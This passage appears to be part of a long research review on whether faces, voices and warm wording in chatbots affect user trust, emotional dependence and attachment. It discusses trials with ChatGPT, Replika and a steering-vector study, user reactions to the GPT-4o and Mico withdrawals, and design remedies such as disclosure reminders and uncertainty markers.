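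A face might still cause overtrust by making people slower to lose trust after a mistake. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Ewart de Visser and colleagues in which people's trust in more humanlike agents fell less when the agents made errors. Carter and colleagues cite contrary evidence that humanlike head movements made novices trust a robot more only until they understood what it could do.

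Both findings could be true. Learning how a robot works may correct a false first impression, while users may easily forgive an occasional error from a familiar face. If so, the risk would be greatest for a system that is usually right and whose users never learn when it is likely to fail.

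## Whether a voice or a face deepens dependence over weeks of use

In the six-country trust experiment, people sent more messages to the humanlike chatbot but didn't entrust more points to it. Longer conversations could be the start of dependence, but one session is too short to tell, because it takes longer than that to form a habit or neglect friends.

A single session can also give the wrong impression, because people can feel better after each chat and still be lonelier by the end of the month if the chats replace dinners with friends. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment in which one 15-minute conversation with a helpful, empathetic chatbot significantly reduced people's loneliness, about as much as talking to another person did. The benefit appeared again when people talked to the chatbot every day for a week.

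### How researchers measure dependence

The easiest measure of dependence is time spent, which software can record, but long hours may only mean that someone uses a chatbot for work. Researchers therefore also ask users about distress at losing access, loneliness and contact with other people, and give them questionnaires about problematic use.

Some measures of problematic use come from research on addiction. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. The posts can't show how common such problems are, because only people who were already worried wrote them.

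A person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A widow who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might be very upset to lose it but see her friends as often as before. A student might feel nothing for a chatbot and still be unable to finish an essay without it.

### Four weeks of text or voice

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the most direct test of whether a voice deepens dependence, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

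The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The neutral voice had a professional, emotionally distant personality, and the engaging one was livelier than ChatGPT's default. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest had no set topic. The combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

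Four questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), contact with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use of the chatbot (1 to 5).

In the team's first analysis, people who used ChatGPT with either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who used text for the same length of time. However, people who spent a long time with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant effect of mode or topic on any of the four outcomes.

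The revised result rules out a large effect of voice but not a small one. About 327 people completed the trial in each mode, so by a rough calculation the margin of error for a difference between two modes is about ±0.15 standard deviations.

The trial could have missed an effect for other reasons. More than 60% of the recruits did not complete it, and those who left may have reacted differently to the voices. People assigned to voice could still type. The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so comparing later scores with those would miss any dependence that a voice had caused during that week.

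An automated check of the conversations found more emotional cues in ChatGPT's messages in text mode than in either voice mode. The engaging voice used more of these cues than the neutral one, but users did not respond with more emotion. Warm wording may have given text users much of what voice users got from a warm voice.

### Why heavy users did worse

The amount of use predicted outcomes better than the assigned mode did. People had to use ChatGPT for only 140 minutes over the month, and most stayed close to that, but a few used it far more. The heaviest tenth, about 98 people, socialised less at the end than at the start and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

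This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, because people chose how long to talk. Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the trial than at the start, but those who had used ChatGPT more were lonelier than the rest. Both could be true even if ChatGPT made everyone less lonely. Suppose loneliness fell from 2.6 to 2.5 among the 98 heaviest users and from 2.0 to 1.9 among the other 883. The heaviest users would still be lonelier at the end, because lonelier people had chosen to use it more.

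The trial gives some reason to suspect this. People who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations, and the researchers say initial wellbeing could strongly influence both use and final wellbeing.

Measuring how much each person changes controls for where they started, but not for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week will probably go out less and talk to ChatGPT more, even if neither causes the other. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, cautions against concluding that more use is necessarily bad for people.

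The first analysis of voice adjusted for time spent. Because participants chose how long to talk, that adjustment could also hide an effect of voice. Suppose an engaging voice keeps people talking for an extra 100 minutes over the month, and those minutes raise their dependence score by 0.2. The voice has made them more dependent, but a comparison of voice and text users who talked for equally long will show no difference.

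Adjusting for usage time could even make a harmful voice look protective. Perhaps only someone already very attached to ChatGPT would type to it for 500 minutes, while a lively voice could keep an ordinary user talking that long. Among people who reached 500 minutes, voice users would then seem less dependent than text users.

The engaging voice may have prolonged use. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common of the nine conditions was the engaging voice with no set topic. But an even split would have put only about 11 people from each condition in that group, so the excess could be due to chance.

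### Assigning the amount of use

Randomly assigning people to use AI is a better way to test whether use causes loneliness. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the others carried on as usual. In the group assigned to use AI, loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone.

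*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that this trial had 12,365 participants, so it could detect much smaller effects than the ChatGPT trial. Participants enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier, so a design that pleases people in one session may not be good for them over a month.

The result applies to daily personal conversation and may not extend to other uses of AI. Fréget suggests that such conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Writing about personal problems every day might do the same, and the comparison group had no equivalent task.

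UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on a smaller trial that did include a writing task. Each of 296 new university students had one daily task for two weeks: texting another student, messaging a chatbot that acted as a supportive friend, or writing a single sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

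Loneliness and chatbot use may also increase each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a year-long survey of both among more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more, and people who used them more went on to feel more emotionally isolated. But chatbot use did not predict a significant fall on the broader measure of social connection, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

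None of these studies compared a face or a voice with text. They show why such a comparison has to assign users to designs at random, and why it should treat extra time spent as a possible effect of the design.

### Three weeks with Replika

Seeing a companion chatbot as humanlike could affect how much it changes someone's social life. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to text with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the 155 people who finished showed no significant difference between groups in loneliness or social health, which covers relationships and belonging. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is about ±0.3 standard deviations, so the study would probably have missed a harm as small as the French trial could detect.

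The researchers also measured anthropomorphism with questions about Replika's experience, agency, consciousness and human-likeness. People who wanted company or support more on the first day anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40). Initial loneliness, which doesn't always come with a wish to talk to someone, had almost no correlation with anthropomorphism (0.03), although earlier experiments had linked the two.

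People who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported larger effects on their social interactions and close relationships (0.52), usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to anthropomorphise a chatbot, which increases its effect on their social lives. In their statistical model, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting social effects.

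The trial supports the first step of that explanation better than the second. The researchers did not vary how humanlike Replika seemed, so feeling helped by it may have led people to credit it with more of a mind. Anthropomorphism was related to how people rated the effects on their own relationships, but not significantly to their scores on the separate social health questionnaire.

The word-game group gives another reason for doubt. Players who more strongly attributed mental states to the games also reported larger social effects. In the statistical model, this link was about equally strong for word games (0.31) and for Replika (0.30). Some people may give higher ratings on any question about an activity's mind or influence. Only the link between wanting company and anthropomorphism was specific to the chatbot.

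Fang and colleagues found a similar correlation in the ChatGPT trial. People who trusted the chatbot more and considered it more socially attractive also showed more dependence and problematic use. These feelings could lead to dependence, result from it, or both.

### A month with warmer or colder wording

Wording can deepen attachment without a voice or a face. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults chat with a text-based language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions produced jokes, expressions of emotion, claims to have had human experiences and statements of interest in a relationship with the user.

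At the end of each week, people rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, this separation distress was 6.0 points higher with the warmer versions than with the colder ones. Interest in having an AI companion in future was also 5.8 points higher among people who used the warmer versions. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, and for them warmth made no significant difference to this interest a month later.

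In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Over the same month, separation distress rose. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern, known from research on addiction, as continuing to want something while liking it less.

For about 23% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one. By a rough calculation from their figures, the warmer version would raise the share of people showing the pattern from about 21% to 25%.

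Some of the distress may have been an ordinary reaction to the end of the study, because most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. To check the ratings against behaviour, the researchers let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had used it once. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-session or month-long study, so other differences between the two groups could have contributed.

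After a month of warm wording, users also rated AI 11.0 points higher on whether it seems conscious, and 4.9 points higher on whether it really is, than users of colder versions did. A single conversation had no significant effect on the belief that AI really is conscious. Experiments on mind attribution that last a few minutes may therefore underestimate how far regular use can change people's general beliefs about AI minds.

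The warmer and colder versions had almost identical effects on emotional and social health, so greater attachment did not improve or worsen wellbeing. Distress at losing a chatbot therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot has made someone lonelier.

### Avatars and the fading of novelty

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a chatbot with an animated or realistic avatar to the same chatbot without one over days or weeks. In the closest experiment, described in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, people watched a demonstration and imagined a chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality, which places digital images in a view of the real room. With an emotionally intelligent chatbot, the imagined avatar increased closeness and psychological benefits but further reduced people's desire for offline relationships. Because people were reacting to an imagined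 companion, these results can't show whether they would see their friends less.

To detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two designs, a proper trial would need about 700 people per design to finish. Comparing four designs (text, an orb, a cartoon and a photographic face) would therefore require about 2,800 people to finish. If people dropped out at the rate they did in the ChatGPT trial, the researchers would have to recruit more than 7,000.

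Nobody knows whether the effects of a face fade over weeks. Abubshait and Wiese found that the difference in perceived mind between their more human and more mechanical faces shrank after 160 trials, but those trials took place within one session. A face might lose its appeal over time, as warm wording did. But warm wording kept increasing attachment after its appeal had faded, so designers cannot assume that the risk of dependence falls when ratings of a face do.

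### What this means for the four views

The revised ChatGPT results don't show that voice users became more dependent than text users. They should have if humanlike detail makes people see more mind and seeing more mind makes them dependent. This is evidence against a large effect of voice, but a face could still have a large effect, since ChatGPT had no face in any condition.

People who wanted company anthropomorphised Replika more, which gives some support to the projection view that users see the mind they want. If this view is right, the effect should also be stronger with a sparse design, but that can't be tested here because everyone in that group used the same app.

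The best evidence for the view that words matter more than pictures is that wording alone changed attachment and beliefs about AI consciousness over a month. The ChatGPT trial is less favourable to this view, because giving the voice a more engaging personality did not significantly affect dependence. Its two personalities may have been too similar, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared models that ranged from avoiding a relationship to actively seeking one.

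Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment was highest with a moderately warm model and lower with the warmest. They compare this to the uncanny valley and suggest that extreme warmth and claims of human experience went beyond what people expected of a machine. This fits the view that appearance and behaviour must match, although the models in their trial had no visual appearance. In the counselling experiment, claims of human experience worked better beside a woman's photograph. If that pattern lasts for weeks, a realistic face might have little effect on dependence by itself but make people more receptive to the intense warmth that put them off in plain text.

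## Attachment to deployed chatbots with and without a face

No trial has yet compared the same chatbot with and without a face over weeks, but millions of people have used commercial chatbots with very different looks for much longer. Four products cover most of the range. ChatGPT has no face. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a character called Mico, a blob with a cartoon face. Replika has a human avatar that users customise, and the Grok app has Ani, a fully animated anime character. These products differ in much more than their looks, so the comparison is rough, but it includes long attachments that experiments rarely capture.

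### ChatGPT and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

ChatGPT users see text and OpenAI's abstract logo, and can also talk to the chatbot aloud. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, an older model known for its warm manner. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

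*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X over nine days that month. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Some people had named the model, including one who wrote, "I lost Solace today."

These percentages describe posts rather than users. Only 381 accounts wrote the posts, and people campaigning in public have a reason to describe their grief vividly. The grief was not confined to English speakers, since *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of "a friend of my heart".

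Many protesters were also angry about users' rights and the governance of AI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme and found that about a tenth concerned these issues. People can object to losing a product they pay for without being attached to it.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When announcing the retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", but that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number of people strongly attached to it could be lower, because some used GPT-4o for creative work, or higher, because free users could no longer choose it. Developers can still use the model through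 OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The protests over OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o are good evidence that people can become strongly attached to an AI system without a face. The logo and the page stayed the same, so users must have missed how GPT-4o wrote or spoke, or their history with it.

Users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and, as its title indicates, traced the difference to something other than empathy. People who have talked to one model every day for a year may simply notice when its familiar manner disappears.

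### Copilot's Mico

Microsoft introduced Mico on 23 October 2025. The Star's *Microsoft hopes Mico succeeds where Clippy failed* (2025) describes it as a floating cartoon face shaped like a blob or flame, so it combined an abstract body with an iconic face. Mico moved and reacted while the user spoke aloud to Copilot.

Microsoft wanted Copilot to seem more personal and supportive after years of emphasizing productivity, according to Axios' *Microsoft bets on friendlier AI companion called Mico* (2025). In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou described Mico's design as a middle course between developers who give their AI no body and those who build AI girlfriends.

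Microsoft also had a commercial reason. Five months before the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, believed people who saw Copilot as a friend or therapist would find it harder to switch to a competitor. In his launch post, Suleyman wrote that the company was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". The two positions are compatible, since a company can want loyal customers without wanting them to talk for hours. But loyalty based on friendship is a form of attachment, which a user could find hard to give up even if each conversation were short.

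In August 2026, Microsoft began removing Mico from Copilot's voice conversations, though the voice remains. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says that the character taught the company about "warmth, expressiveness, and how people want to talk with AI". Mico continues as a tutor in Learn Live, where Microsoft thinks it has more to react to.

No published study seems to have examined attachment to Mico. This lack of research doesn't show that a simple cartoon face prevents attachment, because the character appeared in voice conversations for less than a year before its removal began, and many people use Copilot for work.

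### Replika's avatars and the 2023 update

A Replika user chats with a human avatar whose name, appearance and clothes they can choose. They can also call it, or use augmented reality to see it in the room with them. Paying subscribers can make it a friend, sibling, mentor, partner or spouse, and roughly half of users have made it a romantic partner. The avatar was still customisable when researchers recruited Replika users for interviews in early 2026.

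Users can become very attached to a chatbot. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, surveyed 101 users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things, on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, above a favourite car, app or brand but below a pet, at 75. Although these users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, they expected to be about equally disappointed by losing either. Both groups came from online fan communities, which probably attract the most devoted users.

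Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts and found one way that seeing a mind in Replika can lead to dependence. As *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises it, users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. Someone who believes this has a reason to open the app even when they get nothing from it.

*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes a user who couldn't go for a walk without talking to Replika and said the app was cutting into meals and sleep. The study attributes such overuse to isolation and to Replika's constant availability and agreeable replies. A text-only chatbot could have the same effect on an isolated person.

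On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users worldwide, and chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

De Freitas's team compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, but positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because more people were posting. The share of posts that were negative is therefore a better measure, and it rose by about 11 percentage points. It had hardly changed at the same time of year in 2022. In late March the company let anyone who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

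As De Freitas and colleagues describe it, the update changed what Replika would say but not how it looked. Many users still felt their companion was gone. A Reddit user quoted in *Technically Love* (2026) complained that it had "been replaced with a safe zone rated PG-13 Replika". De Freitas and colleagues explain this reaction with earlier research, which found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by their morality, personality and memories, and less by surface features.

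After both withdrawals, users grieved over a change in the chatbot's behaviour. ChatGPT had no face, and Replika users kept their companions' faces. Neither event shows how users would react if a company changed a companion's face but kept its personality. Users who had spent months choosing that face might object just as strongly.

### Grok's Ani

xAI launched Ani in July 2025. Users see a three-dimensional anime girl who moves and changes expression as she talks. In Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature*, a reviewer describes a character designed to flirt, with an emotional voice and strange, jazzy background music. Users had to reach a certain relationship level before they could unlock a sexual mode, Social Media Today reported.

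Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, assessed Grok in January 2026, when the app still offered companions. It criticised relationship levels and "streaks" that unlock special clothing, and push notifications that continue sexual scenarios. It concluded that these features create dependency and unhealthy attachment. This was an expert judgement of the app's features, and the organisation did not measure attachment among users.

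Someone who opens the app every evening may be attached to Ani's face, enjoy the sexual content or want to protect a streak. Sexual uses accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to a report covered in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026). That figure is for Grok as a whole, so it can't show how much of Ani's appeal is sexual, but it is a reminder that an animated companion may be popular for reasons other than its expressions. Because these motives are hard to separate, Ani is the least useful of the four products for studying the effects of expressiveness, even though its design is the most expressive.

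### Comparing heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison between a chatbot with a human avatar and one without. It surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The table's rows use different scales, so the last column gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

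| Rating of the chatbot | ChatGPT | Replika | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 2.44 | 6.61 | 1.31 |
| Trust as a confidant | 4.03 | 5.74 | 1.20 |
| Perceived mind | 3.81 | 5.74 | 1.19 |
| Sentience | 2.14 | 5.43 | 1.09 |
| Trust in its advice and abilities | 4.49 | 4.56 | 0.05 |

Replika users saw far more mind in their chatbot and loved it far more, as the first view predicts for a product with a human avatar. But the two groups trusted their chatbot's advice and abilities almost equally. This fits the experiments in which an AI's apparent feelings did not make people more willing to follow its factual advice.

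However, the groups already differed before they were asked about the chatbots. Replika users were more inclined to see consciousness in machines generally (by 0.50 standard deviations) and to believe that artificial beings have a spirit (by 0.76). They were also older, less educated and more depressed.

One such difference, the general tendency to see consciousness in machines, would account for roughly 0.25 of the 1.19 gap if each standard deviation of that tendency raised perceived mind by half a standard deviation. Several differences together could explain more, but some may result from using Replika, and subtracting those would hide part of Replika's effect.

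Much of the gap must also come from product features other than the face. Replika's makers market it as a companion and let users choose a relationship with it. Someone who wants ChatGPT's help with a spreadsheet has little reason to love it, and a photographic face probably wouldn't change that. Even so, about a third of the 15 ChatGPT users Manoli and colleagues interviewed had come to use it for emotional support or felt some emotional connection with it. One young man who felt isolated after moving to a new city used it as a counsellor.

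Public protests are less useful than this survey for comparing designs, because they show how many people are attached but not what share of users they make up. Suppose a faceless assistant has 100 million users and 1% of them are strongly attached, while a companion app with a human avatar has two million users and half of them are. Each has a million attached users, who might write equal numbers of grieving posts on Reddit, but attachment is 50 times as common on the companion app. The GPT-4o protests therefore suggest that people can become attached to a chatbot without a face, but they don't show whether a face makes attachment more likely.

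### How users picture a faceless system

Many people who love a faceless chatbot give it a face. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Pictures of couples and discussions of relationships with ChatGPT dominated the most viewed posts. One woman announced her engagement to a chatbot called Kasper, which had "chosen" her ring from photographs she sent it.

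The pictures support the projection view that users fill in what a sparse design leaves out. They give less support to the claim that sparseness makes people see more of a mind, because these users evidently wanted more detail than the product gave them. Their relationships often began by accident, while using AI for something practical. If the pictures came later, they can't have caused the attachment, though looking at a portrait every day might deepen it.

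The sample probably exaggerates how common such portraits are, because pictures tend to attract votes and someone who has never imagined what ChatGPT looks like has no portrait to post. It is also impossible to tell from the posts how much of a mind members see in their partners, because the community bans discussion of whether AI is sentient, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues report.

Interviews give a better idea of what people imagine. For *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) recruited 17 people with close relationships to AI companions. For three weeks, the participants kept a diary of moments when they might want their companion with them. The researchers then added a companion to the participants' photographs to suggest how it might look through augmented-reality glasses.

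Six of the 17 used only general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Four of them thought of their companion as male or female, and two gave it no particular gender. A voice may have suggested the gender in some cases. One woman over 65 had a romantic relationship with a male companion through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but when she imagined it in her car, she pictured a blue ball of flames that pulsed as it talked. A user can therefore be deeply attached to a faceless system without picturing a human face.

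Two users of products with avatars gave the clearest accounts of projection. A man who spent more than two hours a day with his Replika said a body would make it more vivid but "can also limit my imagination", because his mind filled in the gaps when there was only a voice. A younger man in a romantic relationship with Ani thought "imagination is literally everything" with a voice alone, whereas a virtual body might be limited to a few movements, such as spinning and waving.

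But nearly all the participants also said that a body would make their companion feel more present. The two responses are compatible, since a face could strengthen the feeling that somebody is there while leaving less room to imagine who it is. The first two views would then each be right about a different part of the experience. The interviews can suggest this but not establish it, because participants reacted to edited pictures and had not lived with the companions they imagined.

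### The same product with and without a face

Comparisons within one product avoid many of these problems. *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023) tested a research chatbot with and without a face. On average, people who saw the face rated the chatbot more favourably on all but one question, although not all differences were statistically significant. The test measured opinions of the chatbot, which poorly predict whether people would miss it after a year.

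Replika users vary in how much they care about the avatar. *Technically Love* sorted Reddit posts about AI romance into topics. One topic, with 97 posts from eight communities, was the visual features of companion apps. The paper quotes a user who asked whether their Replika's 3D avatar would act out what they told it to do. Another user complained that Replika's avatar didn't notice when they opened the app, while the one in a rival app, Paradot, did. This resembles the finding from the experiments on eyes that signs of attention made an object seem more alive.

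Comparing people who dress and upgrade their avatar with people who ignore it would not clearly show whether the avatar increases attachment. Someone who already loves their Replika is more likely to buy it clothes, so the first group would probably be more attached even if the avatar had no effect. Customising also takes effort, and people may value a character partly because they made it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign users to receive a ready-made avatar, design their own or have none.

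Chen, Zhan and Jin found that the same person can want a chatbot companion to have a body in one situation but not in another. One woman said she would text her companion from the bath but would never want to see it there. A man said he would prefer only a voice while cooking, so that he wouldn't burn the food. Their relationships apparently did not depend on seeing the companion all the time, though both were describing what they would prefer, not what they had tried.

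Mico's removal from voice conversations could provide better evidence than OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, which changed the chatbot's words but not its interface. Microsoft is removing the face while keeping the voice, and it is updating accounts in batches. If the order of the batches is unrelated to how people use Copilot, the company could compare people who have lost Mico with similar people who still have it, to see whether losing the face makes people talk to Copilot less often or confide in it less. The same update removes group chats and other features, so Microsoft would need to focus on people who had never used those. Even then, the comparison would measure only the effect of losing a simple cartoon face, and perhaps only among people who had never been very attached to it.

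## Whether plainer interfaces protect users

A company can replace a chatbot's face with an orb without changing the model behind it. If that reduced overtrust or dependence, it would be one of the cheapest safeguards. The four views differ on whether it would, and they lead to conflicting design recommendations.

### Conflicting advice for one chatbot

Suppose a company worries that some users are becoming too attached to its chatbot, the one from the failed-interview example with a woman's photograph and sympathetic replies. Supporters of the first view would remove the photograph. They would prefer an orb to a cartoon, because people can see even two dots as eyes.

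Supporters of the projection view would expect the orb to make things worse for lonely users, who could imagine whatever companion they wanted. Supporters of this view would instead replace the photograph with something definite and clearly not human, such as a detailed picture of a faceless machine. The first view gives no reason to object, since the machine's detail isn't humanlike, so the two camps could agree on the machine while disagreeing about the orb.

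On the third view, an interface should look as capable as the system is. This makes sense for a weak system, because a realistic face would make it seem more capable than it is. It is harder to apply to a model that writes beautifully but sometimes invents facts, because its prose would justify a more impressive look than its accuracy would. Matching can also raise trust without making the system more trustworthy, as it did with the AI counsellor Cure, which made the same points whichever picture it had.

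Supporters of the fourth view would leave the photograph alone and rewrite the replies.

Removing the face probably wouldn't reduce overtrust much, since a humanoid picture made students no worse at spotting the ship classifier's mistakes. No one has tested how removing it affects dependence, but users became attached to GPT-4o, which has no face. There is more evidence on the effects of changing the wording.

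### Removing humanlike language

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 papers and found nine kinds of change researchers had proposed to make a system's text less humanlike. They include dropping "I", avoiding verbs such as "think" and "understand", and stating that the system isn't human. Eleven of the papers proposed such changes, but only five tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism.

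Cheng and colleagues gave 350 Americans four chatbot replies each, from a set of 700, to find more ways of making replies less humanlike. Participants highlighted whatever seemed human in each reply, then rewrote it to make it less humanlike. Two people read each reply, and at least one found something humanlike in about 80% of the set. Feelings or opinions were the most common (46% of replies), followed by social skills (42%) and cognitive abilities (40%). The researchers had chosen replies partly to cover these behaviours, so the figures don't measure how common the behaviours are in everyday use.

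Removing humanlike language from a chatbot's replies is hard. "I'm sorry" suggests an emotion, sympathy for the user and a self that has both. In another of the researchers' examples, a chatbot writes, "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" They suggest removing the pronoun, the claim of empathy and the personal question. That leaves nothing of the reply, so a designer would also have to decide what the chatbot should write instead. Even the standard disclaimer "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" uses "I" to deny a human quality.

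The month-long British trial of warmer and colder models suggests that colder wording can weaken attachment without improving wellbeing. It is better evidence on this question than the study by Cheng and colleagues, which didn't test whether the rewritten replies changed how anyone felt or behaved.

In the six-country trust experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike delivery and warmth together raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.39 points, while delivery alone raised them by 0.20 and warmth alone by 0.18. By these estimates, a company that started with both and removed only the warmth would lose about half of the increase.

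Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue from their results that regulators should adapt rules to different cultures instead of restricting humanlike design everywhere. Their null result in the trust game weakens the case for restricting it everywhere to prevent misplaced trust. The experiment is much weaker evidence about dependence, since each participant had only one conversation.

### Showing uncertainty

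Designers could instead leave the tone alone and have the system show when it might be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and marks 30 as doubtful. If 15 of the wrong answers are among those 30, a user who checks only the marked answers will catch 15 of the 20 errors. If the assistant had marked 30 answers at random, the user would catch about six. The benefit depends on how well the marks match the errors.

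Removing humanlike language can conflict with this safeguard. Some of Cheng's participants thought that "maybe", and even "Confidence: 100%", made a system seem to have a mind, because it appeared to consider whether it was right. A designer who deletes every humanlike phrase might delete the warnings that help users most. The researchers asked how these phrases came across but did not measure whether people followed the advice.

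For factual advice, keeping the warnings seems better. A user who thinks a chatbot can doubt but checks the answers it marks as uncertain is safer than one who sees no mind in it and believes everything it writes.

### Reminding users that they are talking to an AI

Lawmakers have preferred the simpler measure of telling people that the chatbot isn't human. A new law in New York requires companion chatbots to say this at least every three hours and to add that they are "unable to feel human emotion", according to MSUToday (2026). The statement about emotion directly addresses perceived experience.

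A notice at the start can correct a user who believes that a person is replying. It is less likely to change the views of users who already know they are talking to a machine. Most people in the ten-country study rated GPT-4o as conscious even though they knew it was a chatbot.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could harm them. An isolated person may feel that only the chatbot supports them, and a reminder could leave them feeling even more alone. Laestadius also doubts that reminders will do much for people who sought out a chatbot to talk to. Both researchers accept that reminders can help in some situations if companies word and time them carefully.

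They also worry about privacy. WUWM (2026) reports their argument that people who remember that a chatbot is artificial may confide more intimate things, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that seems to conflict with this argument. Participants disclosed more, and felt better supported, when researchers had led them to believe that the chatbot was a person.

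Both could be right. The experiment compared people who had different beliefs about who was replying, whereas a regular Replika user already knows that an AI is replying. For that user, a reminder might only bring back the thought that nobody is there to judge them.

No trial seems to have tested repeated reminders in a companion chatbot, so there is no direct evidence of benefit or harm. A trial would need to analyze lonely users separately, because the average could hide harm to them. Suppose reminders cut daily use by five minutes for 900 people but increase it by 30 minutes for 100 lonely people, who feel worse after reading them. Average use would fall by 1.5 minutes, and the reminders would seem mildly helpful.

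Such a trial should also compare different messages. A reminder such as "You have been talking for two hours" may prompt someone to go to bed, even though it contains no information about their companion. An explanation of how the system works might help by making people warier of contradictory answers, as the video about next-word prediction did.

### What technology workers make of the hazards

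People inside companies choose between these measures with little to guide them. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven online focus groups in October and November 2023 with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers, policy analysts, technical writers and communications staff. The researchers gave participants deliberately simplified statements about humanlike AI in their work and asked whether they agreed.

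The workers identified a wide range of hazards to individuals, to their own fields and to society. But they had several, sometimes competing, ideas of what "humanlike" means, and when they lacked guidance, they relied on partial knowledge from their own jobs. So one member of a team could take "make it less humanlike" to mean removing the avatar, while another could take it to mean cutting the small talk.

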